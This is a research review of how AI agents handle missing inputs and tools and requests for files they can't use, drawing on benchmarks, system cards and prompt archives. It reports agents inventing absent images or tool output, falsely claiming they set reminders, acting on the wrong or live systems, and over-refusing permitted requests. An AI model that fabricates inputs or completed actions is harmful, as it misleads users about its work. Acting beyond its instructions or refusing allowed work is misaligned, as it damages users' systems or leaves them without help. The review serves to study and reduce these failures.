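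General overconfidence can't explain these denials, but it may still contribute to requests for inputs an agent can't use. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher scores on a test of ability for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent could be too optimistic about difficult work and also, because of its training, too quick to deny having particular abilities.

Models can make both kinds of error because they lack information, rely on beliefs about typical AI assistants, or fail to apply what they know. Imitation can also produce both kinds, if models have also learned from older chatbots' statements about what they couldn't do. These explanations therefore fit the overall pattern better than overconfidence alone, but none of these experiments compares them directly on requests for files.

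Because agents can make both kinds of error, researchers should test a remedy both in deployments that accept video and in ones that don't. If they tested only the latter, an agent that always said it couldn't watch video would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong in every deployment that accepts video.

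## Experiments in which an input or a tool is missing

An agent that lacks something it needs can invent it, guess what the user wants, ask for it or say that it can't continue. Researchers test which of these a model does by removing an image, a tool or a detail of the instructions. Most of the available experiments measure how often models invent things or guess wrong, and are less informative about whether agents ask for things they could use.

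### Questions about images that aren't there

The simplest experiment of this kind is to ask a model about an image without supplying the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions in 20 categories across medicine, science, technical subjects and general images. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it was missing more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of the sort that benchmark designers often use, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

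The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of missing medical image, repeating each question 200 times. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. If a user's photo of a mole failed to upload and the software showed no error, the model might therefore diagnose melanoma without having received the photo.

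A model's stated confidence may not reveal that an input is missing or unusable. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average confidence of MedGemma, a small medical model, rose from 57 with a real mammogram to 95 with a blank image or none. If such a model had been told to ask for a better image whenever it was unsure, it would have asked less often with no image than with a real one.

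Whether a model reports that an input is missing can also depend on the kind of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested four open models on questions about several views of one scene, with the images removed. Three of the models never replied that they couldn't answer. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, gave that reply to 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting objects.

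Models do better when the input is obviously useless. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), researchers replaced the images in 183 cases with plain grey ones. None of the nine models reported a lesion, and each asked for a better image. But when the researchers erased only the lesion, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of 219 images. Some of these reports were probably ordinary false alarms, since the models also reported findings in 9% to 31% of unedited images that had no lesion.

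Models might have behaved better with the grey images than with the missing images in *Mirage* because they could recognise a grey image as useless. The models given grey images were also newer, so the two studies don't show which difference mattered. The images with erased lesions, like the animated GIF from the first section, reach the model as normal-looking pictures.

### What the companies' own tests found

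OpenAI tested several models on questions about charts from the CharXiv benchmark with the images missing. It also tested how models respond when every call to their web browsing tool fails, and when a coding task is impossible. The first two columns below come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the other two from the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later. All the GPT models are the "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

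| What was missing | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% to 89% |
| A working browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Something essential to a coding task | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The figures are failure rates, so lower is better. The two halves of the first row aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier document counts responses that a grader classed as deceptive, while the later one counts any attempt to answer. Still, GPT-5.2 clearly did worse than GPT-5.1 on the same test. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 attempted to answer 88.8% of these prompts and 54% of those with more lenient rules. Strict rules prevent an agent from asking for the image, but they can't explain the whole increase, since GPT-5.1 attempted only about 34% of each kind.

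GPT-5's 9% also looks surprisingly low compared with the 60% average in *Mirage*, which included GPT-5. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The CharXiv test closely resembles that training, whereas *Mirage* covers many other kinds of image. A model could therefore learn to notice missing charts without reliably noticing other missing images, such as X-rays.

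Anthropic tested missing files and missing tools separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders and 500 that required tools the model didn't have, such as a command shell or a database connection. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of the first set and 84.8% of the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0% on missing tools. It and other earlier models often made up both the command and its output. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 61.8%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to invent inputs.

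The results on missing tools are more relevant to unusable requests than those on missing images. In the missing-image tests, the model could have read the image if the user had sent it, so asking for it would have been reasonable. A model could get a perfect score on these tests by always replying "Please attach the image", and then make the same request in a product that accepts only text. When a tool is missing, the agent has to recognise a limit of its deployment. But an agent can avoid inventing anything and still ask for an input it can't use, like the database password in the earlier Codex example.

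### Made-up facts in the middle of a task

An agent can also discover a gap partway through its work. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such moments from existing agent benchmarks, including a simulated company where agents message colleagues played by language models. They saved everything the agent had seen up to that point and asked various models for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, then scored the action. For questions that went beyond what the agent knew, it gave 2 points for recognising the gap and asking for clarification, 1 for an unclear response and 0 for an invented answer.

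In one case, an agent messaged a colleague to get a list of people who had attended a company meeting. The colleague asked which department had organised the meeting, which the agent had no way of knowing. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked the user who had assigned the task and said it couldn't continue without an answer. Across all questions of this type, the models invented something in 27% to 50% of cases.

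These rates are approximate, since the judge agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. The models are also old now, the newest including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents sometimes made up the user's reply and carried on when none had arrived, so even a sensible question can lead to an invented input. That finding may stay relevant for longer than the rates.

### Guessing what the user meant

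An agent can act on an unsupported choice instead of inventing a fact. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 routine infrastructure tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The environment stayed the same, so only the wording could explain a difference between versions.

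The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations with three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents could act without asking for confirmation. A program then compared the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else.

The agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only the runs in which the agent acted. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of these runs were fully correct. When the target was vaguest, 8.6% were fully correct, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%.

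The agents acted about as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Higher stakes make a question worth asking more often in the value-of-information calculation, so a rational agent would have been much more cautious with live systems.

Whether an agent should guess depends on how much harm a mistake would do. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode completed the most tasks correctly, at 36.8%, but overstepped in 46.3% of runs. Haiku in Claude Code completed 21.4% correctly and overstepped in 27.0%. DeepSeek's rate was therefore 15.4 percentage points higher for correct results and 19.3 points higher for harmful ones. Not counting the value of any questions Haiku asked, DeepSeek is the better choice only if the average mistake does less than 0.8 times as much harm as a correct result does good, and deleting the wrong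 production database would do far more harm than that.

### When models ask

Ji and colleagues also had a language model classify the final message in runs where the agent took no action. Haiku in Claude Code ended by asking a question in 44.5% of all runs, while DeepSeek did so in 1.7%. A person who checked 100 of the classifications agreed with 85.

The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. For Haiku in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose to 63.1% at the second-vaguest level of intent, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when only the target is missing, the agent can see several branches and ask which one the user means, but when the whole instruction is vague, it has nothing specific to ask about. The same tendency might lead agents to ask for a screen recording when someone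 reports a visual bug, since that is an obvious request, but the study didn't test requests for files.

How often a model asked also depended on the software it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this might be because Codex gives the model a more visible way to ask, though they didn't test that explanation separately. Given this gap, researchers can't assume that a model's tendency to ask in one product applies to another.

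OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in a set of realistic health conversations. This made its answers more precise when it already had enough information, but it did worse when something might have been missing. The overall score barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.6%, so it would not have revealed the change in the model's questions. OpenAI also monitors whether models ask too much, under the name "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". It now says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, which is close to the value-of-information rule.

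None of these experiments measures whether an agent can use the answer. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, the test ends after one action, before any reply, so the model earns full marks for asking even if it couldn't use the answer. That is reasonable for a missing fact like the name of a department, which anyone could supply as text. In the infrastructure study, the researchers classified the agent's last message, and nobody answered it. Their category for questions covers the task's target, scope and purpose, so a request for a recording or a password has no category of its own.

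### A test that would catch unusable requests

To detect requests for inputs an agent cannot use, researchers could independently vary whether the task needs a particular artifact, whether the deployment can use that artifact, and whether the user has a substitute that the agent can use. Combining these conditions gives eight situations.

In the dropdown menu example, the artifact is a screen recording. In the tasks that need the recording, the menu flickers and the agent can't tell why from the code alone. In the others, a menu label contains a spelling mistake that the agent can find by searching the code. One deployment has a working tool for turning video into images, and the other has no such tool. The researchers would keep everything else the same, including the model and the user's opening message for each task.

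The substitute could be a Playwright trace, the log of page structure and events described earlier, saved in a form the agent can read. In the cases with a substitute, the user mentions having one. In the rest, the user says that a customer reported the problem and that they can forward the customer's recording but have not seen the fault themselves. If the user had seen it, the agent could always ask for a written description, so every case would have a substitute.

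If the agent needs the recording and can use it, it should ask for it, or use the trace if that is enough. If it can't use the recording, it should ask for the trace if there is one. If there is no trace, it should say before the user does any work that it can't view recordings, and offer whatever help it can from the code. It should fix the spelling mistake without asking for anything.

The simulated user has to do exactly what the agent asks. If the agent asks for a recording, the simulated user should upload a real video file through the product's normal upload route, and the agent should receive whatever the product would normally pass on, even if that is an error or nothing at all. If the simulated user sent a written description instead, the agent would have something it could use, and the test would wrongly count its request as useful. The conversation also has to continue after the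 upload so that researchers can see whether the agent admits that it can't watch the video or describes it anyway.

The researchers would score requests, choices of substitute, admissions of inability and fabricated content separately. The table shows hypothetical results for three imaginary agents. The first three rows cover cases with no trace. The last three cover flickering menus in the deployment that can't process video, and the final two rows also have no trace.

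| Invented result (share of runs) | Never asks | Always asks | Well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a recording it needs and can use | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Requests a recording it needs but can't use | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Requests a recording it doesn't need | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Chooses the trace when the user has one | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Admits before any upload that it can't view video | 10% | 0% | 95% |
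| Invents what the recording shows | 60% | 30% | 1% |

The agent that never asks fails the test because it doesn't request recordings it could use, ignores the trace and often invents what it hasn't seen. It would look slightly better than the well-informed agent if researchers counted only unusable requests. The agent that always asks gets a perfect score in the first row, but the second and third rows show that it asks just as often when a recording is useless or unnecessary. A benchmark that included only the situation in the first row would rank it highest.

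A single average score could miss both faults. In the earlier dropdown example, a fix was worth 1, and the agent had a 0.4 chance of success alone and a 0.8 chance with a usable recording, which cost the user 0.1. Suppose that the agent can also fix the spelling mistake 90% of the time, and leave out the cases with a trace. The agent that never asks then averages

(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.65

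over the two tasks in the two deployments. The agent that always asks does better on the flicker where video works, but it wastes the user's effort in the other three situations:

(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65

The two agents score the same, although they have opposite faults. An agent that asked only when it needed the recording and could use it would score 0.725. This calculation also leaves out any harm from invented descriptions, which would lower the two faulty agents' scores by different amounts.

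Before running the test, the researchers would have to confirm that the agent really needs the recording. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 image questions without the images, and at least one model answered 46.1% of them correctly. Much of this was probably luck, since many questions were multiple choice or yes-no. But at least one model also answered 17.5% of the open-ended questions that had no yes-no answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without the images or video. A correct fix therefore doesn't prove that an agent used a recording or needed one. The researchers should first run each task with and without a usable recording, and keep only the tasks where the recording clearly improves the success rate.

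These experiments should let the agent reply freely, because GPT-5.2's results show how much a strict output format can suppress admissions that something is missing. They should cover several kinds of artifact, such as audio files, private links and credentials, since a model may detect one limit and miss another. With 100 different tasks in each situation, the margin of error on each rate would be at most about 10 percentage points, which is enough to identify agents like the two faulty ones in the table. A hundred tasks are too few to show that unusable requests are rare, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% even if an agent makes none in 100 runs.

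## Experiments that tell the model what it can use

Developers could try to prevent agents from asking for inputs they can't use by telling the model which inputs its deployment accepts. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this changes what agents ask for. The closest, *Empty Commitments* by Tang and colleagues, compared three ways to stop models from making promises they can't keep.

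### Promises in five deployments

The researchers used 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder, an alert, a call from staff, or remembering a fact for the next conversation. They took 140 from public collections of voice commands and customer-support messages and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two sets of chat logs, including WildChat, but kept nothing from them because people rarely asked those chatbots to do anything later.

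One of the five deployments has no tools, and another has a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets the agent act later. The other three each add one thing to these tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff. In each deployment, the models answered every request with and without a short paragraph of facts about their situation. For the deployment with no tools, the paragraph begins "You run only when the user sends a message." It adds that the model can't act between messages, remember past conversations or contact anyone.

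A response counts as a failure if the agent promises something the deployment can't do, promises something feasible without making the necessary tool call, or claims an action that never happened. The researchers also measured over-refusal, where the agent declines something the deployment allows.

With no tools and no facts, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses on average. They made an impossible promise in 37.2% of responses, and in 8.7% they claimed something like "Done! I've set a reminder." Qwen3.5 9B failed least often (35.5%) and Ministral 3 14B most often (59.7%). OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%.

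The 45.9% depends on the mix of requests. The open-weight models failed on 51.7% of the template requests but only 26.2% of the voice commands, averaged over the general-assistant and customer-support versions of the prompt. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled all the responses, including its own, and human annotators agreed with 69% of the failures it flagged in a sample. Tang and colleagues calculate that the open-weight rate would still be at least 31.5% if all such disagreements were false alarms. So the gap between the small models and GPT-6.1 Sol is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

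### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is the paragraph of facts. The second is a "capability card", which contains similar facts and adds instructions. In the scheduler deployment, the card lists the two scheduling tools. Under its instructions, the model must call the right one immediately and must not promise any later action it has not scheduled. If no tool can do what the user wants, the model should say so and help in some other way.

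The third remedy leaves the prompt unchanged and checks each finished reply before the user sees it. If the checker finds a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove any promise or claim not backed by a tool call. The checker flagged 29.2% of the replies.

The table gives the changes for the open-weight models in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools (45.9% at first) | Failures with a scheduler (14.8% at first) | Over-refusal with a scheduler (6.9% at first) |
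|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph of facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

There is no column for over-refusal with no tools, because that deployment can't do anything the requests ask for, so every refusal is correct.

In the last two columns, the failure rate covers all 293 requests, while the over-refusal rate covers only the 193 that the scheduler could serve. For each model, the card therefore prevents about 13 failures and causes about 17 wrong refusals. The card does more good than harm only if a failure is at least 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. It might be, since someone who wrongly believes that a reminder is set could miss a payment, while someone who is refused can set the reminder on their phone. Rewriting prevents about 37 failures and causes one or two wrong refusals.

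Rewriting probably looks somewhat better here than it is. The same checker decides which replies to rewrite and grades the results, so failures it misses don't count against rewriting. The checker was a frontier model supervising much smaller ones, and a company would have to pay to run it on every reply. Rewriting also can't add a tool call, so the user gets an honest reply but still has no reminder. In the memory deployment, rewriting raised over-refusal by 5.0 points.

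### Why facts alone helped only where nothing was possible

A model with no tools cannot keep a promise to fulfill any request in the benchmark, so if it takes this into account, it should decline every request and suggest something else. The share of responses that openly declined rose from 41.2% to 63.8%.

A model with a scheduler should respond to "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" with a tool call. The paragraph mentions the scheduling tools but doesn't instruct the model to use them. A model that has been told it runs again only when a scheduled task comes due can still promise a reminder without scheduling one.

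The results by category support this explanation. In the scheduler deployment, the facts lowered the failure rate on memory requests from 62% to 50%, averaged over both versions of the prompt. The scheduler can't help with these requests, so declining was correct. On the three categories it could serve, the models failed in 3% to 6% of responses without the facts and 4% to 9% with them. The near-zero average therefore seems to combine a small benefit on requests the agent couldn't serve with a small loss on those it could.

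Even with no tools, the models failed in 25.0% of responses after reading the facts. On memory requests, they failed 56% of the time, although the prompt stated that they don't remember past conversations. A lack of information can therefore explain only about half of these failures. The rest seem more like the result of habit, or of the model not applying information it has. The capability card cut the overall failure rate to about 5%, so the models could mostly act on the facts once the prompt included instructions for using them.

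These models also seem to be cautious out of general habit rather than in response to their tools. Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its responses when it had no tools, but when it had a scheduler, it used the tool in 77.1% of responses and almost never refused wrongly. Qwen3.5 made the fewest mistakes with no tools but wrongly refused 15.0% of the requests that the scheduler could serve. The paragraph of facts lowered Qwen's over-refusal to 10.9% but nearly doubled Gemma 4 12B's, from 9.3% to 18.1%, so a developer who adds such a paragraph has to test it on the model they use.

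The facts also helped GPT-6.1 Sol when it had no tools, reducing its failures from 4.4% to 1.7%. With a scheduler, it made no wrong refusals but used the scheduler in only 34.8% of responses, compared with 54.8% for the open-weight models. In most of another 36.5%, it asked a question before acting. Some of these questions were surely necessary, because "tomorrow" doesn't specify an hour. But Tang and colleagues didn't measure how many were necessary, so part of GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage may come from asking the user for more.

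### From promises to requests for files

Tang and colleagues' checker would not catch an unusable request. It exempts promises such as "once you send the file, I'll review it", even if the agent can't open the file. If a reply mainly asks the user a question, the checker usually labels it "other" rather than a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate therefore isn't evidence that it avoids asking for things it can't use.

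Promises that depend on the user's next message are common. In the deployment with no tools and no facts, every other kind of promise was impossible to keep. Including these promises lowers the impossible share from 100% to 53.1%, so they must make up about 47% of all promises there. With a scheduler, including them lowers the share from 34.8% to 22.8%, which implies that they make up about a third. These figures include offers such as "want me to draft it?", and few of the promises can have concerned files, since the users were asking for reminders and similar services.

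Researchers could extend the checker fairly easily. It already records which abilities a promise requires, but its list of abilities includes sending a file and not receiving or reading one. They would add those two abilities, record the file types each deployment accepts, and remove the rule that exempts promises awaiting the user's next message.

The results on promises probably apply best to deployments that accept only text. An agent that can't receive files resembles an agent with no tools, and telling it plainly about that limit should reduce its requests for uploads. This might work better than it did for promises, because users in the benchmark wanted something the model couldn't do, so an honest model had to disappoint them. A user with a flickering menu wants a fix and doesn't care whether the agent works from a recording or a description.

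Giving the model facts failed in the scheduler deployment, but that may matter less for requests, because an agent that can't use an input should usually ask a different question instead, which needs no tool call. An exception is an agent that can use a file only through a tool, such as one that has to cut a video into stills before viewing it. If its prompt says only that the model takes text and images, the agent may stop asking for recordings it could have used. In the earlier calculation for the dropdown menu, a usable recording was worth 0.30 and a written description 0.15, so the agent would lose 0.15 each time it made this mistake.

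Rewriting should also work better for requests than for promises. A rewritten promise still leaves the user without a reminder, but if the software changes "send me a recording" to "describe what happens when the menu flickers" before the user sees it, the user loses nothing and the agent gets something it can use. Nobody seems to have tested any of these predictions.

### Lessons from WildChat for a count of requests

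Tang and colleagues also estimated how often the assistants in WildChat, which had no tools, made promises they couldn't keep. They searched 49,368 assistant turns for phrases such as "I'll" and "remind you", then had the checker judge all 6,569 matching turns and a random sample of the rest. From this they estimated 2.7 impossible promises per 1,000 turns. People then reviewed 49 of the promises the checker had flagged and confirmed only 7, which lowers the estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000.

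Most of the false alarms were promises inside a story or email the user had requested, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. A count of unusable requests in WildChat would have the same problem, since "please attach the file" is normal in a draft email. Searching for keywords would also miss cases. By the checker's estimate, about 14% of the turns with an impossible promise contained none of the phrases.

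### What developers have put in system prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to instruct the model. *System Prompts*, Anthropic's public archive of past prompts for its Claude apps, includes one form of an early line about links and videos: "Claude cannot open URLs, links, or videos." If the user seemed to expect Claude to open one, it was supposed to explain that it couldn't and ask them to paste the relevant text or image. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert, who explained that the company added the line in mid-March 2024 to stop Claude from thinking it could open URLs.

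This line states a limit and gives the model something usable to ask for instead. Neither source includes figures on how well the line worked. The July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3 contains it, but the prompt released the same day for the smaller Haiku 3 does not.

By April 2026, Anthropic was also trying to prevent the opposite mistakes, false denials of access and needless requests to the user. Its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs the model to search for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as the user's files or calendar, and to use its tools before asking the user to look something up. The model should ask a question at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

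The 9 November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page for that model, lacks the older line about links and videos. It does include a reminder that a user may refer to a file without having uploaded it, and that Claude should check. The June prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian edition, has the same reminder and also lacks the line.

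There may be a good reason for removing it. Claude can now search the web and run code in some chats, so a flat statement that it can't open links would often be wrong and would lead it to deny abilities it has. Anthropic may also describe the limits somewhere else. According to its current index page, *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the system prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026) notes that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork either. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these pages whether Claude is told in a particular deployment that it can't watch video.

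Adding every limit to the system prompt may not solve the problem. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic reports that the company's newest models do better with fewer instructions, and that examples tend to constrain them. This is a reason to state limits briefly and put each one next to the tool it concerns.

### What coding agents send to their models

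The system prompt is often a small part of what a model receives. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,886 releases of five coding agents. The researchers ran each release once in an empty folder, gave it the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request it sent to its main model.

In the latest releases, tool definitions, which consist of each tool's name, description and input format, took up most of the request in three of the agents:

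| Agent | Tool definitions as a share of the request |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% |
| OpenCode | 63.2% |
| Codex | 40.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% |

Claude Code's system prompt made up only 13% of its request. The description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, was 19,290 characters, more than all of Claude Code's other instructions combined. Developers can therefore put important limits in tool descriptions, and anyone who reads only the system prompt will miss them.

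The study doesn't show how many agents tell their models which files a user can usefully send. Paixão and colleagues sorted the instructions into twelve categories, such as communication and tool use, but none is specifically about accepted inputs. They didn't sort the contents of the tool definitions or test how the instructions or definitions affect the models' behaviour.

They did find that the instructions and tools given to a model can change suddenly. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored the 18 definitions. In the release with the search tool, a model that didn't search might not know that it could take a screenshot, and might ask the user for one. Across the five agents, 29% of updates changed the instructions or tools. Researchers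 who compile a list of affordances for a log study should therefore record the exact release as well as the model.

Old limits may also stay in place after they are no longer needed. For the four open-source agents, only 48% of the changes to instructions or tools that the researchers traced came with an explanation. A developer who finds a line forbidding requests for video, with no record of the reason, can't easily tell whether it is still needed.

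### Capabilities that programs declare to each other

Software often has the necessary information in machine-readable form but doesn't pass it to the model. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A client, part of the agent's software, connects to a server that offers tools.

In earlier versions of the protocol, the client and server began each session by exchanging lists of the features they supported. *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, which includes a copy of an older specification, gives the examples of a server declaring that it offers tools or prompt templates and a client declaring that it can handle notifications. Both sides then had to keep to these declarations throughout the session.

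The July 2026 revision removes this opening exchange, and the client now sends its capabilities with every request, according to the Model Context Protocol's change list (2026). The client can also request the server's capabilities whenever it needs them, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in a comparison based on the release candidate. The protocol's *Versioning* page lists this revision as the current one.

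The declared capabilities in these examples are features of the connection, such as support for notifications, so even exchanging them perfectly wouldn't show whether the model can watch a recording. The model usually learns about a server from the names and descriptions of its tools, which the client adds to the model's input. If a tool accepts only images but its description says "files", the model has no way to know that other file types won't work.

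Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that describes what it can do. In the 2025 version of the protocol, the card lists the media types the agent accepts by default, such as plain text or PNG images, and can list different ones for a particular skill. Another agent can read the card and avoid sending a video to an agent that accepts only text and images.

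But the card is meant for other agents. It may never reach the model inside the agent that published it, and that model could still ask a user for a video that the card rules out. A declaration can prevent such requests only if the software puts it into the model's input. Tang and colleagues generated their paragraphs of facts from each deployment's settings. A developer could generate a sentence listing the accepted file types in the same way, and it would update automatically when the product changed.

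### A weak and an adequate tool description

Suppose an agent has a tool for requesting files from the user. A weak description might read:

> `request_file`: Asks the user to upload a file.

This is accurate, but an agent that reads it has no reason not to ask for a screen recording. A more useful description, for an invented product, would be:

> `request_file` shows the user an upload button and waits for one file. It accepts PNG and JPEG images, PDFs, and plain text such as logs and CSV files, up to 20 MB. Images appear in the conversation, where you can see them. Other files go to /uploads, where you can open them with `read_file`, which reads only the text layer of a PDF. You cannot use video, audio or animated images. For a fault that involves movement or timing, ask for two or three screenshots or a written description. If a file is too large, ask for the relevant part. Look in the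 working folder before you ask. These limits also apply when you ask for a file in an ordinary message.

The list of types and the size limit let the agent rule out files it could not receive or read. Without the location, an agent may receive a file and not find it, or open it with the wrong tool. With the note about PDFs, the agent can ask for scanned pages as images instead.

The suggested substitutes should reduce the risk of over-refusal, since an agent told only that it can't use video might stop asking about visual faults altogether. Checking the working folder avoids needless requests. The final sentence is included because agents often ask for files in plain text without calling a tool, and a model might otherwise apply the limits only to the upload button.

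The description is about 670 characters long, less than 1% of the request that Claude Code sent in Paixão and colleagues' study. Its main drawback is that the company has to keep it up to date. If the company adds video support and forgets to update the description, the model will wrongly tell users that it can't use video. The upload button should also enforce the same limits, so that a user who tries to send a video gets an error immediately instead of waiting through a long upload for a confused reply.

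### Do better descriptions change behaviour?

The available evidence is about which tools models choose. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that use the Model Context Protocol and found thousands of tool descriptions that described inputs incorrectly or didn't explain what the tool returned. In a controlled experiment, the researchers altered descriptions and measured which tools models selected. How well a description explained the tool's function had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by the description's accuracy (8.8%).

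These effects are moderate, and they concern which tool a model chooses. A model that chooses the right upload tool more often may still ask for the wrong file. The result does show that models respond to the content of descriptions, which they must do for this remedy to work.

A direct test could reuse the two deployments from the previous section, one with video and one without, and give the agent either the weak description or the adequate one, adjusted to match the deployment. If the adequate description works, requests for recordings should fall only in the deployment without video, and requests for screenshots or written descriptions should rise there instead.

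The researchers could add a deliberately false description that says the deployment accepts video when it can't use it. If the agent then asks for recordings much more often than it does with the accurate description, its requests depend on what it reads about its deployment, and developers can fix them by correcting that text. If it asks about equally often with all three descriptions, better documentation probably won't fix the requests, and developers would have to check replies before sending them or change the model.

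## Training experiments: rewarding questions whose answers can be used

The usual way of training a model may encourage requests for inputs an agent can't use. Researchers have tested alternatives that judge a question by what happens after the user answers it. Their experiments mostly used questions that a user can answer in a few words, not requests for files, so the results show which methods are promising but not how much they would reduce requests for unusable inputs.

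### Why a rater may prefer the wrong request

In ordinary preference training, raters read a conversation and choose between possible next replies. Developers then train the model to favour the kind of reply the raters chose.

Suppose a developer reports a flickering menu, and a rater compares two replies from the agent, one asking for a recording and the other for a written description. The recording seems likely to show more. The conversation ends before anyone uploads anything, so the rater has no reason to suspect that the agent can't watch it.

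The table uses the earlier numbers for this example. Each value is the chance of a fix minus the burden on the developer. A recording the agent can't use leaves the chance of a fix at 0.4, the same as with no help.

| Reply | Value the rater expects | Value once the task is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a recording | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30 |
| Asks for a written description | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 |

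The rater scores asking for the recording 0.15 higher, but asking for the description scores 0.25 higher when the finished task is rated. Even if the agent recovers by asking for a description after the upload fails, the total for that attempt is only 0.45. Some common training methods use only the order of the two replies, so this rater's scores would push the model towards asking for recordings, while a rating of the finished task would push it towards asking for descriptions.

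Raters who see only one turn can also undervalue questions in general. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters tend to prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a question that delays the answer. Ordinary training could therefore produce an agent that asks too rarely and, when it does ask, asks for the wrong thing.

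An experiment with a shopping chatbot shows how much early ratings can mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a small Llama model on ratings from the end of each conversation and another on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. A larger language model supplied the ratings. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it.

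| Ratings used in training | Shoppers' rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Early ratings had rewarded the first chatbot for raising expectations, for example by claiming that a product had 8K resolution when it didn't. An agent that asks for a recording also raises an expectation, but only by implying that it can use the recording, so the effect may be weaker.

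### Rating a question by its answer

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. For each question, their model wrote six possible clarifying questions. Simulated users with different meanings in mind replied to each clarifying question, and a second model used the replies to answer the original question. The training then favoured the clarifying questions that most often led to correct answers.

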